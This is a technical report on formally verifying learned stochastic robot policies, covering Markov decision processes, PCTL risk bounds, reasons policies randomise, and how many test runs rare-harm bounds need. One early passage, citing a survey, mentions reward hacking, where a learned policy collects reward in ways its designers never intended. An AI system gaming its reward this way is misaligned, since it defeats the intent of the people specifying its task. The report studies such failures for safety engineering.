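# Formal verification of learned stochastic robot policies in unstructured environments: why testing and multi-objective learning fall short

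## Learned robot policies and what it means to call one safe

A robot policy is the rule by which a robot chooses its next action from what it observes. Engineers once wrote most policies by hand, but many robots now learn theirs by trial and error or from examples. A learned policy is often stochastic, meaning that it gives each possible action a probability and draws one at random, so the same observation can lead to different movements. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement. For a robot arm, the requirement might be that it hits an obstacle in at most one task out of a thousand.

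In *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?*, Pathak, Metta and Tacchella (2014) argued that a learned robot needs a proof of this kind, and that trials and careful training are not enough. They were writing about robots that learn stochastic policies and then work in unstructured environments, places whose layout, objects and people nobody can fix or fully know in advance.

### How a robot learns a policy

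In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, a program scores the results with numerical rewards, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards behaviour that earned more total reward. An arm that fetches cups might get +10 for reaching the cup, −1 for every second it takes and −50 for touching anything else. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, by doing it or by steering the robot through it, and the algorithm fits a policy to recorded pairs of observation and action. With either method, the policy is now typically a deep neural network, which is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Nobody can read those weights the way they would read a program.

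Rewards and demonstrations both specify a robot's task indirectly, and both have well-known failures. In their survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacking, where a policy collects reward in a way its designers never intended, and overfitting, where a policy fits its demonstrations too closely and fails outside them. They add that neural network policies perform poorly in situations unlike their training data and that small malicious changes to the input can cause errors.

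Trial and error near people is dangerous, so the learning usually happens in a simulator. Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella, in *A Case for Robust AI in Robotics*, sketch how this might work for a robot that shares a workspace with one person. At the factory, the robot watches a trainer do the task and learns its own part offline in simulation. It ships only after experts have checked the policy. The buyer then calibrates the robot at home and changes its behaviour to suit their preferences. Those changes can make a safe robot unsafe, so the authors add a second check in the home.

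### What makes a place unstructured

A fenced factory cell is structured because the conveyor, the parts and the fence stay where the plan puts them. In a home, the furniture moves, a child leaves a toy on the floor and a dog wanders unpredictably. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards writers from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, also contrasts workplaces with homes, but for products in general. Employers can control risk through training, procedures and compulsory protective equipment, while a household may have none of these. The guide also tells standards writers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, including misuse by children.

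Robots also work in unstructured environments outside the home. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) describes robots for nuclear sites, offshore platforms and space, and lists burning buildings, sewers and strong underwater currents among the places where one might rather send a machine than a person. The corridors of a damaged plant no longer match the drawings, and the next foothold on rough ground may give way. Fisher and colleagues observe that the more decisions engineers delegate to the robot, the stronger the verification has to be, because there is no human operator to fall back on.

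Environments can be more or less unstructured, and this affects what anyone can prove about a robot in them. A proof needs a list of the situations the robot can meet and, for a stochastic robot, the probabilities of moving from one to the next. In an unstructured environment, someone has to guess or estimate at least part of that.

### States, actions and chance

The usual model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, rewards, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the present state and action. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, illustrate it with a robot on a grid of six cells. In one cell, the robot can choose to go east, which succeeds with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it was with probability 0.4. The robot chooses the direction, while the probabilities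 reflect everything outside its control, such as people in the way, noisy sensors or faulty hardware.

From here on, this report uses a smaller example. An arm must reach a goal, and an obstacle stands close to the shortest route. The arm starts in state F, far from the obstacle. It can go directly, which brings it in one step to state N, near the obstacle, or it can try a detour.

| State | Action | Steps | Next state and its probability |
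|---|---|---|---|
| F | direct | 1 | N (1) |
| F | detour | 4 | goal (0.9), back to F (0.1) |
| N | continue | 1 | goal (0.98), collision (0.02) |

The task ends at the goal or in a collision. The direct route takes two steps and a detour takes at least four, so a penalty for every step gives the learner an incentive to take the direct route.

A policy for an MDP is a function π(s, a) that gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. The probabilities in each state add up to 1. A policy is deterministic if, in every state, it gives some action probability 1; otherwise it is stochastic. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also allow policies that depend on the robot's whole history, but the ones here depend only on the current state. In the arm example, a single number q describes the policy. It is the probability of going direct from F, and the arm has learned q = 0.5.

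Such a number can come out of learning quite naturally. Pathak, Metta and colleagues, in *Verification of Agents learning through Reinforcement*, trained a simulated arm to defend a goal at air hockey and used a common rule, the softmax:

π(s, a) = exp(κQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(κQ(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the learned estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, the sum runs over all actions b available in that state, and κ sets how strongly the policy favours actions with higher estimates. If only two actions are available and their estimates are equal, each has a probability of 0.5. If κQ is higher by 7 for one of them, the other still has a probability of about 0.0009, and no finite difference reduces it to zero.

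Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, only chance. The MDP and the policy together become a Markov chain: states and the probabilities of moving between them. To find the probability of moving from s to s′, one weights each action by how often the policy takes it:

P(s, s′) = Σ_a π(s, a) · p(s′ | s, a)

With q = 0.5, the arm moves from F to N with probability 0.5, from F to the goal with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and from F back to F with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The row for N is unchanged because the arm has only one available action there. This chain leaves out the length of the detour, which doesn't matter when asking whether the arm ever collides, but calculating how long the task takes requires adding the intermediate states or assigning a duration to each move.

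### Writing safety as a bound on probability

An ISO/IEC guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and what counts as tolerable depends on the context and on "the current values of society". ISO/IEC regard the everyday idea that a safe machine cannot hurt anybody as a misunderstanding. Their guide discourages the word "safe" even as a label, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

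A risk bound makes the probability part of risk exact by setting the highest acceptable probability of a stated harmful event. For the arm, the event is a collision and the bound is 0.001 per task. Severity is reflected less directly, in which event is chosen and how low its bound is set. Brushing a cushion and striking a child would therefore need to be treated as separate events with separate bounds. Because the arm's bound is per task, an arm that just meets it and does twenty tasks a day will collide once every fifty days on average.

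Engineers write such requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL. The logic starts from labels that are true or false in a state, such as "collision" or "goal", and joins them with "and" and "not". It then describes sequences of states with "next" (true in the following state) and "until" (one thing holds up to the moment another becomes true), where "until" may carry a limit on the number of steps. "Eventually" is a special case of "until". The operator P puts a bound on the probability that the robot's run fits such a description. For the arm:

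- P≤0.001 [eventually collision]: the probability of ever colliding is at most 0.001.
- P≤0.001 [collision within 20 steps]: the same, but only for the first 20 steps.
- P≥0.95 [not collision until goal]: with probability at least 0.95 the arm reaches the goal without having collided on the way.

The first line is the safety requirement for the example. An arm that never moves would satisfy it perfectly, which is why it needs a companion like the third line. (Textbooks often shorten "eventually" to the letter F, which has nothing to do with the arm's starting state.)

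The result also depends on which model one checks the formula against. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define an MDP as meeting a requirement only if every possible policy meets it, including the most reckless. Checking the same formula against the Markov chain tests only the policy the robot has learned. This second check is the one that matters for a finished robot, and it is much easier to pass.

Requiring that the arm never collide would not help anyone choose between robots, because nearly every robot would fail. A softmax policy keeps some probability on every action, and the world adds chance of its own, like the 0.02 at N. The learned arm would therefore fail the requirement, and so would an arm that went direct once in a million attempts. *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, by Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to get policies for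 a robot that must cross a square grid, with sides from 48 to 1,024 cells, without entering a "fatal" cell. The learned policies ended in a fatal cell with probabilities between about 0.10 and 0.19, and the paper set a bound of 0.001. A robot that fails in one run out of six and a robot that fails in one out of a thousand would both violate a requirement never to enter a fatal cell.

Some requirements can be judged with a plain yes or no. In *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2019) studied a humanoid robot that hands objects to a person. One of their rules limits the robot's hand to 250 mm/s when it is within 10 cm of the person. A designer can build a limit like that into the controller beneath the learned policy. But their main requirement was a minimum success rate, which for the same robot was 95% of handovers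 on a production line and 60% in a research laboratory.

Webster and colleagues expressed the 95% as a formula stating that the robot eventually reaches the state "handover successful" with probability at least 0.95. They acknowledge that this state means only that the robot has let go of the object, which the person may still drop. A proof of the formula would be sound, but it would not rule out a broken cup.

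Because of that gap, this report distinguishes testing, formal verification and validation. Testing means running the robot, or a simulation of it, in chosen cases and recording whether it meets the requirement in those cases. Formal verification means proving that a model meets the requirement, accounting for every behavior the model allows. Validation means finding out whether the system does what its users need where they will use it, which includes checking that the requirement itself is right.

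### The three claims of 2014

Pathak, Metta and Tacchella presented their four-page paper at a conference in San Diego in October 2014. The robot was the iCub, a humanoid built for research. The three claims discussed here come from the paper's abstract. The reasons for them come from companion papers by members of the same group, and those papers do not always support the claims exactly as worded in the abstract.

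According to the abstract, others had already demonstrated that multi-objective learning alone does not ensure "globally safe behaviours". Multi-objective learning trains a policy on several goals at once, such as speed and safety, by weighting them, ranking them or limiting some of them. *A Case for Robust AI in Robotics* objects that the safety requirement reaches the robot only through the rewards. It concedes that the resulting policy will "most probably" satisfy the requirement, but nothing guarantees this, and the relation between the size of a reward and a formula in PCTL is unclear. For example, no rule converts a reward of −50 for a collision into a collision probability below 0.001. *Hierarchical Abstraction for Verifiable Learning*, by Pathak, Pulina and colleagues, goes further and asserts that tuning the rewards cannot reduce the risk to an arbitrarily low level. The lack of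 a guarantee follows from how the method works, but whether the risk has such a lower limit depends on what learning achieves in practice, which only experiments can settle.

The abstract also faults "learning-specific methods", presumably meaning learning methods built for safety, because they yield deterministic policies, which it calls less flexible or effective in practice. *A Case for Robust AI in Robotics* instead makes this complaint about planning methods that need the transition probabilities in advance and always return a deterministic policy. The authors' real concern seems to be the case they say existing methods leave uncovered, where nobody knows the transition probabilities and the best policy is stochastic. It is less obvious how often that case arises. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that for a known MDP and a single requirement, some deterministic policy is always among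 the best, although it may need memory if the requirement is complicated. The abstract's claim therefore depends on robots having good reasons to act at random, such as the adversaries, symmetries and trade-offs that Bacci and Parker (2022) mention in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The last claim is that both shortcomings disappear, "under certain restrictions on state-space", if designers write the safety requirement in PCTL, check the learned policy against it by computer, and repair the policy if it fails. Repair means changing the policy as little as possible until it passes. In *Verification-Enhanced Learning for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella call the aim "demonstrable safety". They define this as a proof that the design reduces undesirable events to an acceptable level, and distinguish it from safety that comes from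 following strict design rules. Some evidence that this could be done came from *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013), in which an iCub robot learned in simulation to reach for objects close to obstacles, much like the arm above. Automatic repair was "highly effective" at bounding the probability of unsafe behaviour.

According to *Hierarchical Abstraction for Verifiable Learning*, the method works only if states and actions form a discrete set. On the iCub, the researchers got such a set by designing a limited number of low-level arm movements by hand for the learner to choose from. Dividing a continuous space into very fine cells instead makes the computation grow exponentially. In the 2014 abstract, the group promises safety for robots in unstructured environments, but the method it recommends requires a finite list of everything that can happen there. The group's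 later wording is more careful. In *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction*, Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2015) write of "semi-structured environments" and describe their earlier test cases as "relatively simple and confined".

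## Why learned policies choose actions at random

A basic theorem about MDPs counts against the view of Pathak and colleagues that deterministic policies are less effective in practice. If the MDP has finitely many states and actions, the robot observes the full state, and it has one discounted reward to maximise, then some deterministic policy is optimal. (Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less.)

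To sketch the proof, let Q*(s, a) be the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. A policy that randomises in s gets at most the weighted average Σ_a π(s, a) Q*(s, a). This average cannot exceed the largest Q*(s, a), so the robot does at least as well by always taking the action with that value.

The arm from the previous section illustrates the theorem. Suppose each step adds a penalty of 1 and a collision adds c, and ignore discounting because the task is short. Going direct gives an average total penalty of 2 + 0.02c. Always detouring gives 4/0.9, or about 4.44, because a detour takes four steps and one in ten fails. Going direct is therefore better when c is below about 122 and worse when c is above it. At the break-even point, every mixture of the two does equally well, but no value of c makes a mixture better than both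 pure choices.

A robot in a home breaks at least one of the theorem's conditions, because its sensors never show it the full state.

### Places that look alike

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows how badly the theorem can fail when a robot sees only part of the state. Its example has two states that produce the same observation but need opposite actions. Such states are often called aliased.

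Put in terms of a robot, the example is a corridor whose two ends look identical to the camera. The robot earns 1 each time it crosses to the other end. If it drives into the end wall, it loses 1 and stays where it is. At the left end it should go right, and at the right end it should go left. A memoryless policy, which looks only at the current observation, has to treat both ends alike. With γ = 0.9, the totals are:

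| Behaviour | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Knows which end it is at | 10 |
| Alternates right and left, after a wrong first move | 8 |
| Goes right or left with probability 0.5 each | 0 |
| Always goes right, starting at the left end | −8 |

The deterministic memoryless robot crosses once and then pushes against the wall forever. The robot that chooses actions at random also hits the wall half the time, but it always gets away.

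Randomness is a poor substitute for memory here. In the second row, a robot that remembers only its last move does almost as well as one that knows where it is. Singh and colleagues point this out, but they set policies with memory aside because searching through them could take too much computation. They add that methods for estimating the hidden state usually assume a known number of states and can need a lot of data. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, likewise call methods of this kind "notoriously expensive". Finding the best memoryless policy is also hard. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's proof that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast algorithm that works in every case.

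The complaints about expense date from the 1990s, and computing has become far cheaper since. But memory still makes verification harder, because the Markov chain must include whatever the robot remembers. A single remembered bit doubles the number of states in the corridor example from two to four.

### A limit on risk

Randomness can also pay when the robot sees everything but has to respect a limit. A constrained MDP adds a second quantity, a cost c_t, to the reward r_t at each step t. The task is to

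maximise E[Σ_t γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ_t γ^t c_t] ≤ d

where E denotes the expected value and d is the limit. For the arm, let the reward be −1 per step and let a collision cost 1 and everything else 0, again without discounting. A collision ends the task, so the expected total cost is simply the probability of a collision, and d is the risk bound of 0.001.

Let x be the probability that the arm, starting from F, ever collides. With probability q it goes direct and then collides with probability 0.02. With probability 0.1(1 − q) it tries a detour, fails and is back where it began. So x = 0.02q + 0.1(1 − q)x, which gives

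x = 0.02q / (0.9 + 0.1q)

The same reasoning gives an expected duration of (4 − 2q) / (0.9 + 0.1q) steps.

| q | Collision probability | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always detour) | 0 | 4.44 |
| 0.045 | 0.001 | 4.32 |
| 0.5 (as learned) | 0.0105 | 3.16 |
| 1 (always direct) | 0.02 | 2.00 |

The task gets shorter as q rises, so the fastest acceptable policy takes the maximum allowed risk. Setting x = 0.001 gives q = 0.0009/0.0199, or about 0.045. Of the two deterministic memoryless policies, one is too dangerous and the other is slower. No collision penalty makes this policy the only best choice, because at the break-even penalty of 122 every value of q is equally good.

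Memory helps less here than in the corridor. An arm that goes direct only after two failed detours collides with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0002 and needs 4.42 steps on average. If it goes direct after one failed detour, it collides with probability 0.002, which is too high. Randomising is therefore the best option, but it saves only about 0.12 steps (just under 3%) compared with always detouring.

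This optimum is also open to doubt because the bound of 0.001 holds only before the arm draws its action. About once in every 22 choices the arm goes direct, and anyone standing there then faces a risk of 0.02, twenty times the bound. Someone who accepts an average risk of 0.001 over tasks might not accept that much risk in a single task.

The standard reference on these models is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. With a single limit, an optimal policy for a finite model needs to randomise in at most one state, whereas a softmax policy randomises in every state. Pathak and colleagues note that solving a constrained MDP this way requires knowing the transition probabilities. The section on training with several objectives discusses whether training can find a safe policy without them.

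### Opponents and symmetry

Bacci and Parker compare stochastic policies to mixed strategies in game theory, where a player randomises so that nobody can predict the next move. In a simplified version of the air-hockey example, the opponent shoots left or right, and the arm can cover only one side. If the arm always covers the same side, an opponent who notices will score every time. If it picks either side with equal probability, it stops half the shots on average, whatever the opponent does. The theorem doesn't apply here because the opponent reacts to the policy, so the transition probabilities are no longer fixed.

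Randomness can also break symmetry between robots. Suppose two identical robots reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides at the same moment. If they run the same deterministic policy and see the same thing, both wait or both go every time. If each tosses a coin, exactly one goes with probability 0.5 per attempt, and the chance that they are still stuck after ten attempts is about 0.001. But a rule that the lower serial number goes first would solve this without randomness. The need for randomness is harder to remove when a robot faces an opponent, though few household robots are likely to face anyone who studies them to beat them.

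### Randomness left over from learning

Much of the randomness in learned policies is there to help the robot explore during training. In reinforcement learning, the robot has to try actions that currently look worse, in case they turn out better. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a stochastic policy does this by itself, while a deterministic one needs an added mechanism. This advantage only applies during training.

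Engineers often drop the randomness at deployment. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as common to train a softmax policy and then deploy its greedy version, which always takes the most probable action. Other methods learn a deterministic policy from the start. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), deterministic policies are especially important in several well-known algorithms for continuous control, such as setting a robot's joint speeds or forces. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that deterministic policies are less effective in practice.

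*Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) reports that, in factory scheduling, sampling actions from the policy and always taking the most probable one led to similar total production times. Often the trained policy gave one action nearly all the probability, so sampling almost always picked it. In other cases, two actions had similar probabilities but led to the same schedule. For a robot, similar averages would not show that the two methods are equally safe, because an action drawn once in a thousand times barely changes an average but can account for all the risk allowed by a bound of 0.001.

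### Policies that turn noise into movement

In many recent robot policies, the randomness comes from imitating people, who do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators steer left round an obstacle and half steer right, a network trained by regression to minimise average squared error may learn to steer straight into it. *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes this averaging of valid actions into an invalid one. Generative policies are meant to avoid this problem by learning the distribution of demonstrated actions and sampling from it.

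A flow-matching policy draws a vector of random numbers, called noise, and turns it into an action in small steps. A network computes the direction of each step from the observation and the partly formed action. Only the initial draw is random, so the action is a fixed function of the noise and the observation. Diffusion policies also refine noise into actions, but some add fresh noise during the refinement.

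Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Some generate the movements with a final flow or diffusion component. Others produce discrete tokens, as a language model does, and decode them into movements. Such a policy is stochastic if it samples the tokens at random, but deterministic if it always takes the most probable one.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested whether the random draw helps the robot. They ran trained flow policies in simulation with the noise set to zero, with fresh noise, and with the average action over 64 draws. The success rates were:

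| Task | Zero noise | Fresh noise | Average of 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (push a T-shaped block) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen (several household subtasks) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tool-Hang (precise insertion) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Averaging should have made the policies fail if they had learned to go either left or right. Pan and colleagues also looked at states chosen for their ambiguity, such as those on the symmetry axis of the T, and found a single cluster of actions in each. They then built a deterministic policy that computes its action in two steps and uses noise only in training. On four groups of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, it succeeded in 92.7% of trials on average, compared with 92.5% for the flow policy and 90.6% for plain regression.

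Their explanation is that observations have so many dimensions, and demonstrations are so few, that the data rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. The result may not hold with denser data, because such conflicts could return, and a deterministic policy trained by regression would again average the two actions.

Holding the noise constant can even improve a policy. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) left the trained network unchanged and searched for one noise vector to use at every step. The best vector beat fresh noise in 46 of 51 tasks. On a real arm, after a search of 150 trials that took about half an hour, success at picking up a block rose from 80% to 98% in 50 new trials. Success at assembling a piston rose from 60% to 88% in 25 trials, and success at pushing a cup rose from 40% to 100% in only 10 trials.

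However, a poor choice of vector can badly hurt performance. One vector in the block search succeeded in only 2 of 50 trials. A constant vector commits the robot to one kind of behaviour, good or bad, where fresh noise would mix the two. Patil and colleagues selected vectors for task success, so their results don't show whether the robot also hit things less often with the winning vectors.

### Removing the randomness before certification

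Removing the randomness creates a different policy, which can be safer or more dangerous than the original. An arm with q = 0.49 collides with probability 0.0103, and its greedy version always detours and never collides. At q = 0.51 the arm collides with probability 0.0107, but its greedy version always goes direct and collides with probability 0.02. The developer therefore has to remove the randomness before checking the policy, and the robot has to run exactly the version that passed.

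In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) trained stochastic policies on small game-like models. They computed the probability of certain events both when the policy took only the most probable action in each state and when it could take any action with a probability above zero. In Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, the probability of a collision was 0 with only the most probable actions and 1 with the policy as trained. The gap was probably so extreme because the requirement had no time limit, and a small risk that keeps recurring eventually leads to a collision. In the other two games, the two calculations agreed.

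Removing the randomness also makes checking faster. In a game about avoiding two moving obstacles, the greedy policy could reach 625 states, and its model took 1.5 seconds to build and check. The stochastic policy could reach 15,625 states, and its model took 1,325 seconds.

A developer can usually remove randomness left over from exploration with little loss of performance. Experiments so far suggest the same for the noise in generative policies, although the size of these policies raises separate problems for verification. Where a risk limit makes mixing optimal, removing the randomness slows the robot somewhat, by about 3% for the arm. Where places look alike, the robot needs memory to replace the randomness. Against an opponent who adapts, a robot that doesn't randomize can fail completely. For example, an arm that always covers the same side stops no shots once the opponent has noticed.

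The 2014 complaint about deterministic policies therefore holds only in particular circumstances, but the case for verifying probabilities doesn't depend on it. Even an arm that always takes the direct route still collides with probability 0.02, because that risk comes from the environment.

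## Evidence from running the robot

The most direct way to learn how often a robot does harm is to run it many times and count the harms. The tester doesn't need a model of the robot or access to its weights, and the count includes risk from both the environment and the policy. But the worst harms are rare, and a robot that is far too dangerous can go a long time without causing one.

### How many clean runs a risk bound needs

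Suppose the robot causes the harmful event with probability p in every run, and the runs don't affect one another. The probability of n runs without the event is then (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence in a bound p, the test has to be so long that a robot whose risk is exactly p would get through it cleanly at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

(The inequality reverses because ln(1 − p) is negative.) For the arm's bound of 0.001, this gives 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 clean runs. A bound of one in a million requires about 3 million. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p. Conversely, n clean runs support a bound of roughly 3/n.

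The 95% describes how often the test would pass a robot exactly at the bound. It is not the probability that this particular robot meets the bound, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

The arm from the earlier sections goes direct half the time and collides with probability 0.0105, about ten times its bound. Short tests usually miss this:

| Clean runs | Bound they support at 95% confidence | Chance that the arm has no collision in that many runs |
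|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 90% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 81% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 59% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 35% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | practically 0 |

A tester who runs the arm 20 times will therefore see no collisions in about four out of five such tests. A collision-free test supports only an upper bound of 13.9% on the collision risk, and a risk of 1.05% is well below that.

Good robots can also fail the long test. A robot with a risk of 0.0005, half the permitted level, gets through 2,995 runs without an event only 22% of the time, and even a robot ten times safer than required fails about one time in four. A tester can plan for this by allowing one event in about 4,740 runs, or two in about 6,300. The tester has to choose the limit before starting, because extending the test after every collision until the numbers look acceptable means the result no longer has 95% confidence.

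Testing time depends on the robot. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe AutoEval, a test station that automatically resets the scene and scores the result. One station ran a small arm through about 850 drawer tasks a day, with three human interventions in 24 hours. At that pace, 2,995 runs would take three and a half days and 3 million would take nearly ten years.

### What the calculation assumes

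The formula multiplies the same factor, 1 − p, n times. That is correct only if the runs are independent, the policy stays the same, and the test conditions are a fair sample of the conditions of use.

Random actions make repeated trials more independent, but not fully. If a deterministic policy starts twenty times from the same position, in surroundings that respond identically, it does the same thing each time, and the tester learns no more than from one run. A stochastic policy samples its actions afresh in each run, but this varies only the robot's choices, not the floor, the lighting or the person standing nearby. Gao and colleagues warn that trials can be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a stretch of continuous operation, and that a 1,000-step run still counts as one trial.

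Randomness also makes rare behaviour easy to miss. If the softmax policy gives an unattractive action a probability of about 0.0009 in some state, there is a 41% chance that the robot will never have taken that action there after a thousand visits. Testers have to leave the randomness on if customers will have it on, because the greedy version is a different policy.

Retraining gives the robot new weights and therefore a new policy, which breaks the assumption that the policy is unchanged. Strictly speaking, the count goes back to zero, because runs of the old policy do not count toward the new one. A team that updates its robot every week would have to complete 2,995 runs every week. Some updates surely change very little, but showing that requires a different kind of evidence.

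Choosing between policies by their test results causes a related problem. Suppose a team has five candidate policies that each fail in 5% of runs, and it tests each of them 20 times. The chance that at least one policy has no failures is 89%. If the team ships that policy and reports its 20 clean runs, it is reporting a lucky result. The chosen policy needs to be tested on runs that were not used to select it.

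The sampling assumption is hardest to satisfy in an unstructured environment. Suppose one home in a hundred has a glass door that the robot's camera misses, and half of all tasks in such a home end in a collision. Across all homes, the risk is 0.005 per task, five times the bound. A company that runs 300 tasks in each of ten homes completes the required 3,000 runs. But there is a 90% chance (0.99^10) that none of the ten homes has such a door, in which case the company sees no collisions. The company would need to test in 299 homes to have a 95% chance of including at least one with such a door.

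The same issue comes up with objects. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands that learn, Abuelsamen (2026) points out that a claim about new objects depends on how many objects were tested. Twenty objects with five trials each make 100 trials, but the success rate is still uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 10 points takes about 93 objects. Abuelsamen could establish the number of new objects for 39 papers, and seven of those tested that many.

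Homes are harder to sample than objects, because a company can test only in homes whose owners agree, and those owners may be tidier or keener on robots than the average customer. More runs in the same homes will not correct for this.

### Trial counts in robot research

Robot experiments rarely involve close to 2,995 runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual limit for manipulation policies at 10 to 60 trials. Of the 113 papers on multi-fingered hands in Abuelsamen's survey, 89 report an experiment on a real robot, and 19 of those 89 don't state the number of trials. Among the 39 papers that give a number of trials for each combination of policy, task and condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15.

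Even a perfect score in so few trials is weak evidence that a robot is reliable. Gao and colleagues calculate that 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, using a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end. The one-sided version, used in the table above, gives 86.1%. Both bounds are below 90%, so the result doesn't rule out a robot that fails more than one time in ten.

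Success rates also depend on how success is defined. Gao and colleagues note that a 90% success rate with retries isn't the same as 90% at the first attempt, and that recording only success or failure can leave out operator help or excessive force. For safety, retries should be counted separately, because a robot that picks up the cup on its third attempt has had three chances to knock something over.

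### Comparing two policies

Most of these trials are meant to show that a new policy beats an old one, which requires different statistics. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, if we accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and a 20% chance of missing a real one. Abuelsamen shows that with 20 trials of each policy, even a gap of 20 percentage points can be noise.

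Pairing the trials can reduce the number of runs needed. The tester starts both policies from the same position and counts only the cases where one succeeds and the other fails. Abuelsamen calculates that distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes 57 matched pairs, or 114 runs, compared with 186 unpaired runs. This assumes that the two policies disagree on 30% of starting positions, and pairing saves no runs if they disagree on half.

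A sequential test saves more by letting the tester look at the results after every trial and stop once they are clear. With an ordinary test this would be cheating, because someone who keeps checking will sooner or later catch a lucky streak. Snyder and colleagues built a test called N-SCORE that stays valid under constant checking. It keeps a running number X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the tester updates it:

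X_new = X_old · (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and the old policy, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that X ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. The tester can stop as soon as X reaches 20 and conclude that the new policy is better. If ξ is fixed at 0.5 and each trial is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, X grows by a factor of 1.5 each time the new policy succeeds and the old one fails. Eight such pairs are enough if the old policy never succeeds where the new one fails.

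Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to recorded runs of a robot on five household and workshop tasks. The original plan had 50 hardware runs per task for each policy, 500 in all. N-SCORE needed 388 when it used only success or failure and 286 when it used partial credit for completed subtasks. An existing sequential method needed 260 on the same partial-credit data, so most of the reduction comes from stopping early and from finer scores rather than from N-SCORE itself. In simulation, partial credit cut 2,000 planned runs to 598. The reduction varied by task. Setting up breakfast took 12 runs per policy, while for one of the five hardware tasks, 50 runs per policy were not enough to settle the comparison. These comparisons still require independent trials under the same conditions.

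### Why the savings don't carry over to rare harm

A tester who wants to bound a rare harm cannot save runs in the same way. A robot with a risk of exactly 0.001 per run has more than a 5% chance of passing any test shorter than 2,995 runs without causing harm. A rule that accepts robots after fewer clean runs will therefore accept a robot at the bound more than 5% of the time, whatever statistical method is used. Stopping early does help with rejecting a bad robot. The arm, for instance, has its first collision after 95 runs on average.

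Partial credit works because it lets every run add information, even when both policies fail. But when the event is a collision and both policies avoid it 999 times out of 1,000, almost every pair of runs ties. Distinguishing a collision risk of 0.001 from one of 0.002 takes about 23,500 runs per policy, by the same formula that gives 356 for success rates of 0.6 and 0.7. A finer measure, such as the smallest distance between the robot and a person, could recover some of the information. But turning distances into a collision probability requires an assumption about how near misses relate to collisions.

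A policy can also perform better in a comparison even though it is more dangerous. In a 20-run comparison, an arm that always takes the direct route would look faster than one that always detours, and about as reliable, because it still reaches the goal in 98% of tasks.

### The old infeasibility results

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described the same problem for software such as aircraft flight controls, where the accepted failure rate is around one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for a single system. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea of avoiding this testing by running several independently written programs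 and voting on their outputs, because the calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently, and confirming that to the required precision takes just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that if a system has run for some time without failing, and there is no other reason to trust it, the chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing is only about one half. A year without failure is therefore weak evidence for a claim about the next thousand years.

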